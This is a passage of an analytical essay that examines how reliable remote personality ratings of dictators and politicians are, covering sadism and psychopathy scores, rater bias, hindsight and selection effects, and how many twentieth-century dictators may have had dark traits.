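| Highest of the other eight scales | 65.6 | 67.7 | 70.1 |
| Lowest of all 14 scales | 50.6 | 59.4 | 52.6 |

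According to the inventory's manual, a T score of 70 or more is a possible sign of a disorder. Hitler reached that score on four scales, Hussein on six and Kim on seven. None of the 42 scores is below the population average of 50. Hussein scored 67.5 on the dependent scale, which is meant for people who cannot cope without someone to look after them. That is hard to believe of him, and suggests that some informants rated him unfavourably on almost everything.

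The inventory also has a scale for psychotic thinking, which covers hallucinations, delusions and extreme suspicion. Hussein scored 89.9 on it, Kim 78.3 and Hitler 73.0. On a bell curve, 89.9 would put Hussein among the most disturbed 1 in 30,000 people, yet he outmanoeuvred rivals and ran a state for more than two decades. The informants may have been describing grandiose propaganda and a well-founded fear of plots. Coolidge and Segal similarly treat propaganda as a symptom when they suggest that Kim's title "Dear Father" borders on the delusional, though a title used by a regime's propagandists is poor evidence of what the ruler believes.

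### What the sadism scale measures

The historians gave Hitler 75.9 for sadism, although the evidence that he enjoyed anyone's suffering is disputed and thin. One reason is that the scale follows the discarded diagnosis of sadistic personality disorder, which required any four of eight signs. Only one of those signs was taking amusement or pleasure in suffering. The others included humiliating people in front of others, disciplining subordinates unusually harshly, and getting one's way by frightening people.

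A ruler could therefore qualify even if he used cruelty only as a means to an end. Hussein's score of 81.0 is evidence that his informants saw him as brutal and intimidating, but a ruler who terrorised his ministers purely to keep them obedient might score nearly as high.

### How rare are these scores?

A T score of 81 is 3.1 standard deviations above average. If scores followed a bell curve, about 1 person in 1,000 would score that high. Hitler's 75.9 for sadism is 2.59 standard deviations above average, a level that about 1 person in 200 would reach. For narcissism, about 1 person in 280 would score as high as Hitler, 1 in 215 as high as Kim and 1 in 130 as high as Hussein.

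These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and sadism is unlikely to follow a bell curve. Most people deny nearly every statement about enjoying or using cruelty, so most scores bunch at the bottom and a small minority spread out far above them. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, for example, which has a long upper tail, about 1 person in 60 would reach 81 and about 1 in 36 would reach 75.9. Under Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the share of people at least *k* standard deviations above average cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + *k*²), or about 9 percent for a T score of 81.

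Researchers would need a very large comparison group to measure directly how rare a score of 81 or above is. In a sample of 1,000 people, a bell curve predicts only one such score, and finding none or three would not be unusual. Coolidge and colleagues do not report the distribution of the highest scores in their comparison group.

Disagreement among the raters adds further uncertainty. The five historians' sadism scores for Hitler were 68, 74, 74, 81 and 83. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 28 would score at least 68, and about 1 in 2,000 would score at least 83. All three dictators seemed far more cruel and domineering than ordinary people to those who rated them, but "1 in 1,000" is calculated from a T score and is not an observed frequency.

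Ordinary people may also be the wrong comparison. In a study that Smith and colleagues summarise, Fiala and co-authors asked 219 American voters to describe Donald Trump on a 70-item version of the same inventory after the 2016 election. Hillary Clinton's voters placed him in the 99th percentile for both sadistic and narcissistic personality disorder. His own voters placed him in the 98th percentile for sadistic and the 94th for narcissistic. On a bell curve, Hitler's score of 75.9 falls between the 99th and 100th percentiles, so supporters of an elected president rated him surprisingly close to how historians rated Hitler.

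The two studies used different versions of the questionnaire and very different raters, so their percentiles are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that any combative leader may score high on the inventory for sadism. To find out how distinctive dictators are, researchers would need the same kind of informants to rate leaders such as Churchill, de Gaulle and Thatcher on the full inventory.

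### Do the three dictators share a profile?

Coolidge and Segal argue that dictators may have a characteristic pattern of "big six" disorders, because the same six scales were highest for Hitler, Hussein and Kim. They measured the similarity by ranking each man's 14 scales from highest to lowest and correlating the ranks. Kim's profile correlated 0.76 with both Hitler's and Hussein's, but the same paper also gives 0.20 for Kim and Hitler and 0.67 for Kim and Hussein.

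Both pairs of figures are correct. The first pair uses all 14 scales and the second uses only the top six. The formula for a rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of scales and *d* is the difference between a scale's rank in one profile and its rank in the other. Two men whose top six and bottom eight scales are the same will correlate highly over all 14, whatever the order within each group. If the order within the groups were random, Σ*d*² would average 35 for the top six and 84 for the bottom eight, and the correlation would come to 1 − (6 × 119) ÷ 2,730, or 0.74. The reported 0.76 therefore adds almost nothing to the fact that the men have the same top six.

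The smaller figures are even less informative, because they depend on the order of only six scales and four of Kim's six scores lie within two points of one another. His antisocial score of 74.1 ranks sixth among his scales, whereas Hitler's ranks second, and this difference accounts for more than half of the Σ*d*² between them. If the psychiatrist's answers had produced an antisocial score two points higher for Kim, his correlation with Hitler would have risen from 0.20 to 0.66. These correlations therefore do not show that Kim resembled Hussein more than Hitler.

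The shared top six is harder to dismiss as chance. Two random rankings of 14 scales would have the same top six only about once in 3,000 tries, and here the ratings of three sets of informants with little in common all produced the same six. Either the three men really were alike in these respects, or the informants, who were historians, Iraqis and a South Korean psychiatrist, had much the same idea of what a tyrant is like. The three studies cannot separate these explanations, because none of the informants rated anyone who was not a tyrant.

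### Psychopathy in larger groups of leaders

In *Alexithymia and psychopathy* (2004), Haviland and colleagues compared 42 past and contemporary political leaders, including ordinary ones, with a profile of a typical psychopath. (Alexithymia is difficulty in recognising and describing one's own feelings.) For earlier research, trained political science students and other observers had sorted 100 statements by how well each described a particular leader. Experts had sorted the same statements to describe a psychopath. A leader's score is the correlation between the two sorts, so 1 would be a perfect match, 0 would be no resemblance, and a negative score would mean the leader tended towards the opposite of the psychopath profile.

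According to Smith and colleagues, the 29 generally respected leaders, including Nelson Mandela and Dwight Eisenhower, averaged −0.14, while the 13 controversial or authoritarian ones averaged 0.21. The difference is in the expected direction, but observers who knew a leader's reputation could hardly have ignored it. More surprisingly, Nikita Khrushchev had the highest individual score, 0.49, and Lyndon Johnson, an elected American president, had the second highest, 0.39.

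Kim Il-sung was also among the 42, and this is the only study with a standardised rating of him. Since Johnson came second, Kim cannot have scored higher than 0.39. It would be odd to conclude from this that Johnson was at least as psychopathic as Kim. Khrushchev and Johnson were boisterous, often crude men whom many people had seen up close, whereas hardly any outsider saw Kim in private. A secretive ruler may get a moderate score simply because observers know too little about him.

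Smith and colleagues name six of the 42 leaders, and neither Stalin nor Mao is among them. If either was in the study, he too scored no higher than Johnson, which would be a strong reason to doubt the method.

Research on American presidents helps to explain how a democratic leader can look so psychopathic. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) used existing expert ratings of 42 presidents' personalities to estimate their psychopathic traits. They separated fearless dominance (boldness, social confidence and calm under pressure) from impulsive antisociality (recklessness and disregard for rules). Presidents high in fearless dominance tended to have better ratings for overall performance, persuading the public and managing crises. Those high in impulsive antisociality had almost none of these advantages, and were more likely to face impeachment resolutions and to be judged of bad character.

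Theodore Roosevelt had the highest score for fearless dominance. In Scientific American's *Seeking a Chief Exec with the Right Stuff?*, Lilienfeld says he would not call someone like that even a partial psychopath, because psychopathy also requires poor impulse control and self-centredness. A single psychopathy score can hide this difference, since two rulers might get the same total, one for nerve and charm and the other for callousness. Only the callous ruler's score would give his subjects strong reason to fear him.

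One of the few psychopathy ratings of Hitler comes from the psychologist Kevin Dutton, who asked biographers of famous people to fill in a 56-question version of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory on their subjects' behalf. Dutton reports in Scientific American's *Would You Vote for a Psychopath?* that Hitler scored very high. However, fearless dominance is one of the inventory's main components, so some of his total may reflect boldness. Separate scores for boldness, impulsiveness and coldness would be more informative.

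Smith and colleagues also summarise studies of narcissism that used the same expert ratings of presidents. Watts and co-authors found that grandiose narcissism, the confident and domineering kind, was associated with higher ratings for presidential greatness but also with unethical conduct. Harden studied 19 presidents who served since 1897. The three most narcissistic, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, held office for only about 16 percent of the period but were responsible for about half of the disputes with other great powers that the United States started on its own. However, Johnson and Nixon governed at the height of the Cold War, when any president would have had more such disputes, and three presidents are too few to separate the effects of character from those of circumstances.

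### Cold War leaders and elected strongmen

*Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025), by Alexander Smith, Juan Graña and colleagues, covers 13 leaders who were central to the Suez Crisis of 1956, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 or the Yom Kippur War of 1973. For the study, 149 specialists rated leaders on 33 psychopathic traits, using an instrument designed for raters without clinical training. They supplied 155 ratings, about 12 per leader, so nearly all of them must have rated only one leader. This makes the leaders harder to compare, because a harsh group of experts would make its subject look worse.

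The higher-scoring leaders came from different political systems and stood out on three of the instrument's six domains: dominance, behaviour (such as recklessness and aggression) and sense of self (such as entitlement and self-importance). Their averages on these domains ranged from about 2.04 to 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4, which is noticeable but not extreme. The other domains include emotional coldness and lack of attachment, which are closer to what most people mean by psychopathy. So, as with the American presidents, the high scores reflect forcefulness and self-regard at least as much as callousness.

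Stalin died three years before the earliest of these crises, and neither Mao nor Kim Il-sung was central to any of them. The study is more useful for showing that a dozen specialists per leader can produce fairly stable average ratings. Someone could repeat it with experts on Stalin and Mao at modest cost.

Nai and Toros (2020) compared politicians with autocratic tendencies with other politicians. They used the Negative Campaigning Comparative Expert Survey, in which more than 1,800 scholars and other experts had rated 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. Nai and Toros classed 14 candidates as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Jair Bolsonaro and Trump. The experts answered two questions about each dark-triad trait, on a scale from 0 to 4.

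The autocrats scored higher on all three traits. Smith and colleagues give averages of 3.05 against 2.15 for psychopathy, 3.39 against 2.77 for narcissism and 2.83 against 2.18 for Machiavellianism. The psychopathy gap of 0.90 points is nearly a quarter of the whole scale. Trump had some of the highest scores in the survey, but leaving him out would lower the autocrats' averages by only about 0.05. The differences persisted when Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates.

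A related analysis of the same survey found similar gaps, with 33 populist candidates averaging 0.75 standard deviations above mainstream ones for psychopathy, 0.57 for narcissism and 0.47 for Machiavellianism. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the psychopathy gap would put about 77 percent of populists above the mainstream average and 23 percent below it, so the populist label is a fairly weak guide to any one politician's personality.

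The 14 autocrats are an imperfect stand-in for dictators. All of them stood for election, and Trump and Bolsonaro later lost one. Nai and Toros identified them as autocrats from political and media consensus, and a politician's reputation as a bully could influence both that consensus and the experts' ratings. Even so, this is the best available evidence that leaders who resent limits on their power have darker personalities, on average, than politicians who accept them. Applying it to dictators like Stalin requires assuming that the difference persists or grows among rulers who abolished elections.

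### The rulers nobody has rated

Nearly half of the 40 studies in Smith and colleagues' review report something about Trump, and fifteen draw on just two sets of ratings, one covering American presidents and the other election candidates. Both sets, by design, leave out rulers who never faced a competitive election. Several German studies asked candidates to describe themselves, but nobody could expect a sitting dictator to answer honestly.

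No study in the review rates Stalin or Mao individually. None singles out Mussolini, Franco, Pol Pot, Idi Amin, Bokassa or Nicolae Ceaușescu either, though some of these six could be among the leaders in Haviland's group whom the review does not name. Hitler, Hussein and Kim Jong-il were all already notorious when the researchers chose them, so the selection was far from random.

The review covers only English-language articles published since 2002, so it leaves out some older work, such as a 1964 study of Khrushchev's personality that it mentions only in passing. Coolidge and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which the psychologist John Mayer proposed a "dangerous leader disorder" with three groups of signs: indifference, intolerance and grandiosity. Mayer compared Hitler, Stalin and Hussein with Churchill, Eisenhower and the elder George Bush, and found that the three dictators met far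 more of the criteria.

That result was almost guaranteed, because Mayer's signs of indifference include murdering rivals and committing genocide, and his signs of intolerance include censoring the press and running a secret police. A checklist like this records actions, so any ruler who had done what Stalin did would get the same score, whatever his personality. Mao was not in Mayer's comparison. Unless he was one of Haviland's 42, the evidence that he had dark traits is entirely biographical.

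## How far can these assessments be trusted?

All five historians who rated Hitler put him well above average for sadism. Their agreement is evidence that the ratings are reliable, meaning that different raters reach similar results. Agreement alone cannot establish that the ratings are valid, meaning accurate, because all five historians could share the same error.

Adding raters makes their average more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

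reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between any two raters' scores. If *r* is 0.57, the average score from eleven raters has a reliability of 6.27 ÷ 6.7, or about 0.94. A second panel of eleven similar people would produce almost the same average scores.

Averaging ratings cancels out the raters' individual errors, but not the errors they all share. Suppose that 30 percent of the variation in single ratings came from rulers' real traits, 27 percent from their reputations, and 43 percent from the raters' own quirks, and that the three were unrelated. Two raters' scores would correlate at 0.57, because they share the first two sources. The average of eleven raters would still have a reliability of 0.94, but would correlate only 0.70 with the real trait. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise that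 correlation only to 0.73.

Correlations between informants also don't show whether their ratings are too high or too low overall. If every informant had rated Saddam Hussein ten points too high on every scale, their ratings would have correlated exactly as before.

A correlation of 0.57 would be unusually high. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined studies in which relatives, friends, colleagues or strangers had rated 44,178 people in all. Two people's ratings of the same person typically correlated at between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the trait. Strangers sometimes agreed with one another more than the person's housemates did. On openness to experience, strangers' ratings correlated at 0.30 and housemates' at only 0.21. Connelly and Ones suggest that this was because the strangers had all seen the same small sample of behaviour and partly relied on the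 same stereotypes. Historians of Hitler are in a similar position, since they have watched the same newsreels and read one another's books.

### Inferring the trait from the deeds

Criterion contamination is the error of inferring a trait from the deeds it is meant to explain. A historian who knows that Stalin approved tens of thousands of executions will agree that he lacked remorse. If a researcher then finds that rulers rated as remorseless killed more people, part of that result comes from the raters' knowledge of the killings.

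Criterion contamination can have a large effect. If psychopathy and killing were unrelated among dictators, but raters based their psychopathy scores equally on the real trait and on the number of people killed, the scores would still correlate at 0.71 with the number killed. Smith and colleagues name this contamination as one reason it is hard to show that a politician's personality caused his actions.

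Telling raters to ignore what happened later does not solve the problem of hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Historians asked to describe Hitler before 1933 have a much harder task, because they have spent their careers studying what he did afterwards.

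### Witnesses and raters with something at stake

Most testimony about a dictator's private conduct comes from people who hated him, depended on him or replaced him. Stalin's daughter, Svetlana Alliluyeva, had depended on him. In *Twenty Letters to a Friend*, which she wrote in the Soviet Union in 1963, she blamed much of the terror on the influence of the police chief Lavrenty Beria. In *Only One Year* (1969), published after she had defected to the United States, she judged her father much more harshly. Stalin had died in 1953, before she wrote either book, so the difference reflects a change in her account rather than in his conduct. She may at last have felt free to say what she thought, or she may have adapted to a new audience.

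The people who take over from a dictator have reasons to shape his reputation. In 1956 Khrushchev, who had helped carry out the purges in Moscow and Ukraine, had good reason to blame the terror on Stalin's character. German generals similarly blamed Hitler. Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff until 1942, published a pamphlet in 1949 attributing the defeat to Hitler's command. Mao's successors had the opposite incentive, because their party still based its right to rule partly on him. Their official verdict of 1981 condemned the Cultural Revolution but ranked Mao's achievements above his mistakes. A rater who relied on official accounts would therefore think worse of Stalin than of Mao even if the two men had identical personalities.

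Defectors can speak freely, but their accounts tend to be biased against the ruler, because contented officials seldom defect and publishers pay more for stories of cruelty than of dull administration. There is also a bias in the ruler's favour, because many of the people he treated worst did not live to describe it.

Researchers' choice of raters can add to these biases. Only five of the nineteen Hitler specialists whom Coolidge and colleagues approached took part, and those five may have been unusually comfortable diagnosing him. Kim Jong-il's only rater came from South Korea, which had never signed a peace treaty with the North. He may have been fair, but there are no ratings from a Chinese or Russian specialist to compare with his.

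Historians partly correct for such biases by giving more weight to testimony that goes against the witness's interest, as when a Jewish refugee described Hitler's grief for his mother. Someone filling in a questionnaire about a dictator may weigh testimony the same way, but the score does not show whether they did.

### The discarded diagnosis behind the sadism scale

The sadism scale that Coolidge and Segal applied to dictators is based on sadistic personality disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association dropped from its manual in 1994. Myers, Burket and Husted (2006), in *Sadistic Personality Disorder and Comorbid Mental Illness in Adolescent Psychiatric Inpatients*, list two objections to the diagnosis besides its overlap with other disorders: few studies had tested its validity, and defendants might use it to reduce their responsibility for crimes. *Results of a survey of forensic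 psychiatrists* found that most respondents with experience of the diagnosis considered it useful, but most also feared its misuse in court.

The evidence on whether sadistic personality disorder is a separate disorder was mixed. One researcher found that 12 of 235 men accused of child abuse met the criteria, and 10 of the 12 had no other personality disorder. But in Myers and colleagues' study of 56 teenage psychiatric patients, 17 of the 18 with sadistic features had another personality disorder.

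Some of the eight signs used to diagnose sadistic personality disorder identified it better than others. According to Myers and colleagues, using violence to dominate someone and taking pleasure in suffering performed best in early studies. Two other signs, disciplining subordinates harshly and restricting the freedom of people close to oneself, barely distinguished people with the disorder from people without it. A dictator might show both of these weaker signs simply because of his position, since he commands many subordinates and his relatives live under guard.

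Several researchers have proposed that a diagnosis of sadism should require pleasure in others' suffering, which would help separate it from ordinary antisocial behaviour. Coolidge and Segal could try something similar by rescoring their existing questionnaires on only the statements about enjoyment. Hitler's score might fall a good deal, since few of his raters can have had solid evidence about whether he enjoyed others' suffering.

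The removal of the diagnosis does not show that sadism is unreal, since a trait can exist without forming a distinct disorder.

### A test of the questionnaire on Donald Trump

Raters of dictators nearly all disapprove of them, so it is hard to tell how much disapproval raises the scores. *Voter Perceptions of President Donald Trump's Personality Disorder Traits* (Fiala, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) partly avoided this problem. It had 219 Americans rate Trump on Coolidge's inventory, of whom about 41 percent had voted for him and the rest for Hillary Clinton. Each first watched 75 seconds of campaign videos that showed Trump in either a good or a bad light, but which kind they watched made no detectable difference to their answers.

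Trump's and Clinton's voters both placed Trump above the 90th percentile for sadistic and narcissistic personality disorder, though by different margins. Clinton's voters tended to see his personality as more disordered in general, but the two groups ranked his traits in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.76.

In *Trump perceived as abnormally sadistic and narcissistic by both conservatives and liberals*, Dolan (2020) reports that Fiala thinks the voters largely agreed about what Trump was like but disagreed about what such traits mean in a leader. Trump's supporters had no obvious reason to exaggerate his faults, which gives some reason to trust their ratings. If Fiala is right, the inventory can detect real traits even when the raters are partisan.

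But the inventory may also give high scores to almost any combative public figure. Voters knew Trump from rallies and television, where candidates boast and attack one another, and the study included no other politician for comparison. For *Voters’ Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, Jose, Roseman and colleagues had 159 Trump voters and 154 Clinton voters rate both candidates for psychopathic tendencies. Each group tended to see the opposing candidate as highly psychopathic. PsyPost's *Authoritarian beliefs predict whether voters see Trump or Clinton as psychopathic* reports that the pattern persisted three years later, although even his own voters rated Trump slightly worse by then.

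These results are compatible with Fiala's. A Trump voter could consider Trump harsher than 90 percent of ordinary people and Clinton harsher still. In that case the high percentiles would partly reflect the difference between politicians in a bitter campaign and ordinary people in private life. The same comparison probably inflates the scores of dictators, though nobody knows by how much.

### Experts, voters and Dutch students

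Nai and Maier (2021) argue in *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?* that voters in a polarised country may be poor judges of their own politicians. They were replying to two psychologists, Wright and Tomlinson, who had compared experts' ratings of Trump with voters' ratings and concluded that the experts were biased. Nai and Maier collected ratings on a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) from 200 American scholars of elections and politics, 1,218 American citizens and 201 students in Amsterdam, and compared raters on the left with raters on the right.

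| Trait attributed to Trump | Experts: left / right | US citizens: left / right | Dutch students: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 6.95 / 6.59 | 6.69 / 5.68 | 6.69 / 6.24 |
| Psychopathy | 6.77 / 6.41 | 6.53 / 4.42 | 6.13 / 5.56 |
| Machiavellianism | 6.69 / 6.30 | 6.57 / 4.48 | 5.97 / 5.80 |

American citizens on the left and right disagreed by about two points on psychopathy and Machiavellianism, whereas experts disagreed by less than 0.4. Experts and students also described the German chancellor Angela Merkel and two Dutch politicians, Mark Rutte and Geert Wilders, in broadly similar ways. Both groups gave Merkel low dark-triad scores, so they do not rate every leader high on these traits.

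The case for trusting the experts is weaker than the table suggests. Only 14 of them were on the right. Those on the left rated Trump so close to the maximum that the scale may hide some of the disagreement. Nai and Maier conclude that right-wing Americans have an unrealistic picture of Trump. They may be right, but the other groups' agreement cannot prove it, because scholars and Dutch students learned about him from much the same media.

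Hardly any specialists on Hitler or Stalin support them, so researchers cannot repeat this comparison with most dictators. Mao might be an exception. Chinese and Western historians differ enough in their overall view of him that a survey of both could show how far ratings of his personality depend on whether the rater approves of him.

### The case for outside observers

Outside observers are biased, but in some respects they judge people more accurately than people judge themselves. Connelly and Ones found that one observer's rating of a student's conscientiousness correlated at 0.41 with academic results, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for students' own ratings. For job performance, the correlations were 0.29 for an observer's rating and 0.20 for self-ratings. Outsiders may be especially useful for judging manipulativeness and planned aggression, which people tend to hide or deny, according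 to *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, a study of prisoners.

Observers can predict a person's work performance better than that person can, even if they have never seen the person at work. In *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, 291 raters described 97 people, and even acquaintances who knew them only outside work predicted their performance better than they did themselves.

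The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld used evidence of this kind to argue against the Goldwater Rule. In Emory University's *Goldwater Rule 'gagging' psychiatrists no longer relevant, analysis finds* (2017), he argues that a direct examination is often unnecessary if there are good informants and a long public record. Interviews can also be biased, since people try to make a good impression. Hitler persuaded several foreign statesmen that he wanted peace, and he might well have misled a psychiatrist too.

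Connelly and Ones's research provides good support for at-a-distance assessment in general, but existing ratings of dictators lack one of its safeguards. They excluded any result in which the same supervisor had rated both a worker's personality and his performance. A similar rule for dictators would exclude nearly every rating that researchers have compared with a ruler's conduct, because the raters already knew what he had done.

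The best observers were people close to the person they rated, whereas most people who have rated dictators never met them. Colleagues' ratings matched people's self-descriptions only slightly better than strangers' ratings did, so intimacy seems to matter more than hours spent together. Intimacy helped less with agreeableness, the trait whose low end most resembles the dark traits, apparently because raters' answers depended on how much they liked the person.

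### What contemporaries saw

People who judged a ruler early in his career could not be influenced by how it ended. The best-known early judgement of Stalin is in a letter to the next party congress, which Lenin dictated in December 1922 while seriously ill after a stroke. Lenin wrote that Stalin, who had become general secretary that April, had gained enormous power and might not always use it cautiously enough. On 4 January 1923 he added that Stalin was "too rude" for the post and suggested replacing him with someone more tolerant, loyal and considerate, and less capricious. In another note from those weeks, about the treatment of Georgian communists, Lenin complained of Stalin's spite.

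In his letter, Lenin noted Stalin's callousness towards colleagues years before Stalin began killing them, but he did not predict mass murder or describe a man who enjoyed cruelty. He also found fault with other leaders, including Trotsky, whom he thought too self-confident. Stalin had verbally abused Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, over the telephone in December 1922, and historians disagree about when Lenin found out. Stephen Kotkin doubts that Lenin dictated the letter, though most historians accept it as his.

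Party leaders shared the letter with congress delegates in May 1924, after Lenin's death, but kept Stalin in his post. Zinoviev and Kamenev supported him because they were more afraid of Trotsky. Four years later Bukharin told Kamenev in a secret meeting that Stalin was an unprincipled intriguer who cared above all about keeping power, and called him a Genghis Khan. Bukharin was losing to Stalin by then, so he was a hostile witness, but he was right about the danger.

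Foreign visitors saw much less. David Lloyd George, a former British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1936 and called him "the George Washington of Germany". After meeting Hitler in 1937, the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, wrote in his diary that Hitler truly loved his fellow men. In September 1938, Neville Chamberlain noticed something hard and ruthless in Hitler's face but still thought he would keep his word.

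H. G. Wells interviewed Stalin in 1934, a year after a famine that killed millions, and wrote that he had never met anyone "more candid, fair and honest". Joseph Davies, the American ambassador, met Stalin in 1938, at the height of the Great Terror, and thought a child would like to sit in his lap. Edgar Snow, who spent months with the Chinese Communists in 1936, was more perceptive about Mao. He saw no sign of megalomania but sensed that Mao could be ruthless when he thought it necessary.

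These visitors usually had only a few hours with the ruler, often through an interpreter, and many wanted to like him. Lloyd George hoped for peace with Germany, and Snow depended on Mao for his story. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. They add that many people did suspect Hitler, Stalin and Mao, but that these suspicions never became common knowledge. Without objective evidence, an accusation looks like slander, and the accuser risks reprisals.

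Lenin's and Wells's judgments of Stalin differ as one would expect if close acquaintances judge character better than strangers. But Lenin had supported Stalin's promotion only months before his warning, and Zinoviev and Kamenev, who also knew Stalin well, fatally misjudged him. Many Bolsheviks in the 1920s thought Trotsky was the one likely to become a dictator. Historians quote Lenin's warning because it came true. To find out how reliable such warnings are, someone would have to collect all the warnings leading Bolsheviks gave about one another, including those about men who never got the chance to rule.

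### A study with the names removed

In a better study, raters would judge disguised evidence from before each ruler took power. The researchers would first choose their subjects by a fixed rule, such as every full and candidate member of the Soviet Politburo in 1922, which would include Rykov, Bukharin and Trotsky as well as Stalin. All of them had lived through the same revolution and civil war, so if Stalin scored higher on these traits than the others, their shared circumstances could not easily explain it. The full sample would also need autocrats who ruled mildly.

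An archivist who takes no part in the rating would then assemble a file on each person from letters, minutes, police reports and school records written before a set date, leaving out later memoirs. For Hitler the date could be 30 January 1933, when he became chancellor. Stalin gained power gradually, so the researchers should try several dates for him. Where many documents survive, the archivist should draw them at random, because someone who expects to find a tyrant will choose the most damning ones.

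The archivist would next remove names, places and recognisable events. *Mein Kampf* would be useless, since any rater would recognise it. After reading each file, raters would guess whom it described, and the researchers would separately analyse the ratings from those who guessed correctly. Dean Keith Simonton used part of this method in 1986, when he had raters judge descriptions of American presidents with identifying details removed. But those descriptions came from biographers who knew how each presidency had turned out.

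Every rater should read every file, in random order, so that a harsh rater is equally harsh on everyone. Raters should score callousness, boldness, manipulation, vanity and enjoyment of cruelty separately, and be able to answer that the file doesn't show whether a trait was present. A different team, with no access to these scores, should record what each person later did with power.

One panel could rate disguised files and a second could rate the same files with the names restored. If Stalin scored 62 for psychopathy when his file was disguised and 78 when it was named, the 16-point difference would be a direct estimate of how much his reputation raised his score. No study of dictators has yet measured this.

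The sample would have to be fairly large. The researchers would need about 28 brutal rulers and 28 others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, which is about the size of the psychopathy gap between populist and mainstream candidates. They would need about 63 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

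The hardest part would be finding enough unaltered evidence. Dictators have had the motive and the means to destroy or rewrite their early records, and the most secretive would have the thinnest files. Kim Il-sung's own regime or the Soviet army might have written almost everything in his file about his life before 1945.

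## What share of dictators had these traits?

Several hundred dictators ruled in the twentieth century. Researchers have assessed the personalities of only a handful, nearly all of them notorious, so the assessments alone are not enough to tell whether most dictators had dark traits or hardly any did. A rough estimate has to start from how common the traits are in the general population and allow for the possibility that people with these traits are more likely to become dictators.

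### How many dictators were there?

Perhaps the most useful list is by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who recorded the leaders of dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. He adapted it from Archigos, a database of both democratic leaders and dictators. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) describes the database as covering 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. According to *svolik_leader*, a guide to Svolik's data, his list has 708 entries from 135 countries, with 650 distinct names.

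The figure of 650 is only a rough count of twentieth-century dictators. Svolik left out anyone who lost power before 1946, including Hitler, Mussolini and Atatürk, and he included some rulers who first took office after 2000. He also counted caretakers, and in 59 entries the ruler stepped down at the end of an agreed temporary term.

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts regimes instead of rulers, and lists 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. One regime can have several dictators. Iran's Islamic Republic, for example, had two supreme leaders in that period. The paper's figures still provide a check on Svolik's total. The 280 regimes lasted a combined 4,587 years, and dictators stayed in power for about seven years on average, which implies roughly 655 dictators. The match is partly luck, since the two lists cover different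 countries and years, but it suggests that 650 is about right.

The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* uses a stricter definition and covers far fewer dictators. It includes 126 who have ruled countries of at least 10 million people since 1950.

One could also count only personalist dictators, who are freest to act on their personalities, but ruthless men would be overrepresented in that group partly because of how Geddes and colleagues define it. When deciding whether a military ruler was a personalist, they consider, among other things, whether he had other officers killed or jailed.

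### The lowest and highest possible shares

If nobody knows anything about the dictators whom researchers have not assessed, the share with a trait can lie anywhere between two limits:

lowest share = dictators shown to have the trait ÷ all dictators

highest share = 1 − (dictators shown to lack the trait ÷ all dictators)

If the ratings of Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il are right, at least 3 of about 650 dictators, or about 0.5 percent, were highly narcissistic, sadistic and antisocial. No dictator has a full rating that shows he lacked these traits, so the share could be as high as 100 percent.

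Biographical evidence barely narrows the range. Althaus and Baumann name ten dictators who they think clearly had elevated dark traits, including Mussolini, Pol Pot and Nicolae Ceaușescu, and say there were many others. Accepting all ten, even Kim Il-sung, about whom so little evidence survives, raises the lowest possible share to 1.5 percent of the 650 dictators. Hitler and Mussolini, two of the ten, died before 1950, so at most eight could be among the 126 that AFPC counts, or about 6 percent of that group. If historians agreed that twenty of the 650 lacked the traits, the highest possible share would fall only to 97 percent.

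Many of the gaps are probably permanent. In *King of the mountain*, the psychiatrist Arnold Ludwig (2002) profiled all 1,941 people who ruled a recognised country in the twentieth century, including democratic leaders. He said in C-SPAN's *King of the Mountain* (2002) that he had read more than 1,200 biographies over about 18 years. Still, he could study only 377 of the rulers closely, or about one in five, because there was much less personal information about the rest.

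Missing evidence would be a problem even for a well-designed study. A random sample of about 85 dictators would normally be enough to estimate the share with a trait to within 10 percentage points. But if only one in five had left enough evidence, researchers could assess just 17. If 8 of those 17 had the trait, the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 9 to 89 percent, depending on how many of the other 68 had it.

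### Why the famous dictators are a poor sample

The unassessed dictators may not have resembled the assessed ones. Writers mostly chose to study Hitler, Stalin and Mao because so many people died under their rule. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, and it can badly distort an estimate.

Suppose that 130 of 650 dictators, or 20 percent, were psychopaths. Suppose that 10 percent of the psychopaths killed enough people to become infamous, but only 1 percent of the others did. That would make 13 infamous psychopaths and about 5 other infamous dictators. Someone who studied only the infamous ones would conclude that 72 percent of dictators were psychopaths.

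This distortion arises only if dark traits make mass killing more likely. People who cite Hitler and Stalin as evidence about dictators usually believe that the traits lead to killing, so they should expect the two men to have had darker personalities than most dictators.

Even if these traits had nothing to do with killing, infamous rulers might still get higher ratings on them because the raters know what the rulers did. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this risk, called criterion contamination, in a footnote.

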